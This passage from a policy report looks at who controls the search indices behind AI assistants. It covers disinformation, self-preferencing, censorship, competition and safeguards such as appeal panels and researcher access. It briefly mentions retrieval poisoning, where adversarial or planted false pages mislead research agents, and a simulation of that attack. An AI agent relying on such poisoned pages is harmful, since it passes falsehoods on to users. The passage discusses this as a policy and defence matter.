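| Alyukov and colleagues | Repeated disinformation | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Referred to a Kremlin-linked disinformation site | 8% |
| ISD | Linked to a Russian state source | Almost 20% |

The studies counted different things, since an answer can link to a state news agency without repeating a falsehood. ISD deliberately included biased and malicious questions, which drew more Russian sources, and NewsGuard picked claims it already knew the network was spreading. The 5% figure is therefore probably closer to what an ordinary user would see, though 13 prompts is a small sample.

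Alyukov and colleagues attribute unreliable chatbot answers more to gaps in the available information, which Lawfare calls data voids, than to deliberate manipulation. When few reliable pages cover a subject, a search engine has little to return except unreliable ones. An index owner that ranked unreliable sites lower would protect every assistant that used its index, but a mistake in that ranking would also affect all of them.

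### Whether more indices would reduce shared errors

AI search services already cite quite different pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Copilot on ten prompts and found that each cited fewer than half of the pages the four cited in total. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of services' 20 most-cited websites, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.2, although pairs of Chinese and Western services lowered it. A planted page that appears in one service's answers may therefore never appear in another's.

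But different citations don't prove that services use different indices. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini. Their sources overlapped by less than 0.2 on average, although Google owns all three. AI services also seem to share more sources when a query concerns a niche subject, according to *Navigating the Shift* (2026). False pages face the least competition on those subjects.

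Different models also make similar errors. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026). One likely cause is similar training data, which adding a second search index wouldn't change.

A large index owner may also be better at keeping false pages out. In a simulation in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), exposure to adversarial pages was 19% with a simple keyword ranker. Rankers that used language models resisted these pages better but needed much more computing power, which a small index owner might be unable to afford. So adding indices would limit how far one poisoned page could spread, but some of the new indices might be easier to poison.

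### When the index owner has its own assistant

A company that owns both an index and an assistant can gain by giving rivals worse results, charging them more or denying them access. The best-documented example of a search engine favouring its own products is Google's treatment of its price-comparison service. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing that service prominently while demoting competing ones. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

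Something similar may be happening in AI search. Grossman found that Google's AI products were significantly more likely than its ordinary search to retrieve content that Google owns. This could be favouritism, or it could be because YouTube videos often explain things well.

There is stronger evidence that index owners refuse rivals access, since Google turned down OpenAI for competitive reasons. The American Economic Liberties Project argues that Google now uses its index, and its payments to be the default search engine, to entrench its AI products. According to Tech Policy Press, Apple signed a multibillion-dollar deal to put Gemini into Siri shortly after the US judgment. That article draws on research partly funded by a Google competitor, but the deal shows how a company that already leads in search can win customers for its assistant.

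The owner of a search index could harm a competitor by giving its agents slightly worse results, which would be the hardest kind of harm for the competitor to prove. Chen and colleagues' experiment showed that poor retrieval makes even a strong model less accurate. An owner could cause some of that loss in accuracy by serving the competitor's agents older pages, and the competitor might mistake this for an ordinary change in ranking.

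An index owner that competes with other agent developers could use safety rules as an excuse to obstruct them. It might leave a rival's application in "safety review" for six months, or demand details of the rival's unreleased agents. Owners also have a financial incentive to sell access. Microsoft reopened Bing to outside developers in 2026, and Google agreed to supply Meta. But selling to a rival makes sense only while the revenue is worth more than the advantage of refusing.

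### When a government wants something hidden

Anyone who can cut off a fraudster's agent can also cut off an opposition party's. Governments already demand that search engines suppress political content. Google censored its Chinese results from 2006 until 2010, when it began sending users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. In September 2021, weeks before a parliamentary election, a Moscow court ordered Google and Yandex to stop showing the phrase "Smart Voting" in their results. Smart Voting was opposition leader Alexei Navalny's plan to defeat the ruling party's candidates. The official reason for the order was that a wool-trading company had registered the phrase as a trademark. A government could just as easily cite AI safety as its reason for cutting off an opponent's agents.

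When a search engine licenses another company's results, it can also inherit their omissions. On June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Bing returned no images for "tank man", the unknown protester who stood in front of a column of tanks, even to users in the United States. DuckDuckGo, which licensed Bing's results, had the same gap. Microsoft blamed human error, but a deliberate removal would spread at least as easily.

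Identity checks would add to the danger. Google developed a search app for China, called Dragonfly, that reportedly linked each user's searches to a phone number. Google said in 2019 that it had ended the project. If the law already required every search provider to verify its customers, a government could much more easily identify people interested in a banned subject.

Democratic governments can pressure companies without a formal order. In 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after American officials condemned it for publishing diplomatic cables, although no court had ordered them to. Targets of such pressure now have a clearer defence in US law, because the Supreme Court unanimously held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But the target has to find out about the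 pressure and then prove it, which is hard when the only sign is an email closing an account.

The most practical protection is another supplier, preferably in another country. A newspaper that lost access to Bing could buy from Brave, and if it lost that too, it could try European Search Perspective. But a fraudster who was cut off could also switch suppliers.

### Safety control against competition

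Having few suppliers makes safety rules easier to apply. A regulator could inspect three index owners thoroughly, but not thirty. Each owner would see more of an agent's searches and be more likely to notice a pattern. A banned customer would also have fewer providers to try. Suppose every provider checks its customers against a list but mistakenly accepts one banned customer in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a fraudster who tries three providers has a 27% chance of being accepted by at least one. With thirty providers, the chance is 96%.

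Competition policy works against concentrated control. The US judgment against Google is supposed to help more companies build search engines and sell results to others. Europe's public index goes further, because people can download copies that nobody can later withdraw. Kagi suggests that governments should eventually fund a free search service, much as they fund public libraries, with "non-discriminatory access to information" for everyone. That aim is hard to reconcile with refusing certain customers. The service would also answer to the government that paid for it, and Kagi accepts that the service's political independence would be a difficult question.

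Safety is not a good reason for governments to keep search concentrated, because the harms described above are already happening and the safety benefit is hypothetical. Concentration gives a few companies the ability to control dangerous agents but doesn't oblige them to do it. For example, Microsoft's contracts don't require developers to test their agents, and Brave sells searches to agents without accounts.

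A law could require every company that sells search results to verify and suspend customers under the same rules, whether it owns an index, resells one or scrapes one. The safety aim would then not depend on the number of suppliers, because any new search company would have to follow the same rules.

Banking shows that oversight can work on a large scale without concentrating an industry in a few companies. The United States has thousands of banks and credit unions, and all of them report suspicious transactions to the same government agency, which can therefore spot a pattern that no single bank sees. Banks may also warn each other about customers they suspect of money laundering.

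Banking also shows how much such duties miss. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Large companies can also be careless. TD Bank, one of the ten largest in the United States, pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for six years. Three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

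The comparison favours common duties, but by less than it first seems. A criminal can't easily start a bank, because a bank needs a licence and access to payment systems, but anyone can run a scraper or download a collection of pages. Common duties would miss these sources, but so would rules that covered only Google, Microsoft and Brave.

Cost is a more serious objection. Microsoft could easily afford a compliance team, but paying for one might bankrupt a small index owner such as Mojeek, and the safety rules would then have made the market more concentrated. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by exempting small customers from identity checks and letting small providers share a verification service. They should be more careful about a shared list of banned customers. It would fix most of the thirty-provider problem, but it would also recreate the power that competition was supposed to break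 up, because whoever ran the list could shut someone out of every search service at once.

### Safeguards against misuse

The most important safeguard is to keep the index owner from making the final decision on bans. The owner needs the power to suspend an account immediately, because a fraud can be over in an hour. But a court or an independent panel should decide on any ban longer than a few days. Neither the owner nor a minister should appoint the panel alone, because the owner may want to hurt a rival and the minister may want to silence a critic. The owner could still close accounts for ordinary reasons such as unpaid bills.

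The panel would need published criteria that describe conduct, such as preparing a fraud or breaking into a network. A vaguer criterion, such as "harmful information", would cover almost anything a government disliked. Officials who wanted someone cut off would have to apply to the panel in writing, and the rules would forbid them from asking an index owner privately, whatever their purpose. The panel would publish each request once any investigation was over.

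A suspended customer should also get a quick appeal, because a start-up with 2,000 users could lose many of them in a week without search. If the panel missed its deadline, the customer would get access back automatically. The panel could let the start-up keep searching during the appeal if it agreed to put a user number on each query and store its logs.

Index owners could also publish regular figures on how many accounts they suspended, for what reasons, at whose request, and how many customers won their appeals. Google has published similar counts of government removal requests since 2010. The figures could help show whether appeals work. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 190 accounts, about 100 of them innocent. If an owner suspended all 190 and no customer won an appeal, something would be wrong with the appeals. Owners should also report how many of the suspended customers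 competed with them. An outside auditor would have to check the numbers, given DuckDuckGo's experience with Google's own figures in Europe.

Researchers need guaranteed access because they can't properly test the largest systems. Zhang and colleagues couldn't fully test their attack on OpenAI's and Google's research agents, because the searches run on the companies' own servers and a full test would have meant planting false text on the live web. Dong and colleagues left out commercial agents for a similar reason. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest search engines, including Google and Bing, to study risks to the public. A further rule could require index owners to provide a sealed copy of part of their index, where researchers could plant a false page and see which agents relied on it.

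Researchers checking for favouritism would also need ordinary customer accounts that the index owner couldn't link to them. Otherwise the owner could give the researchers its best results while still giving its rivals worse ones.
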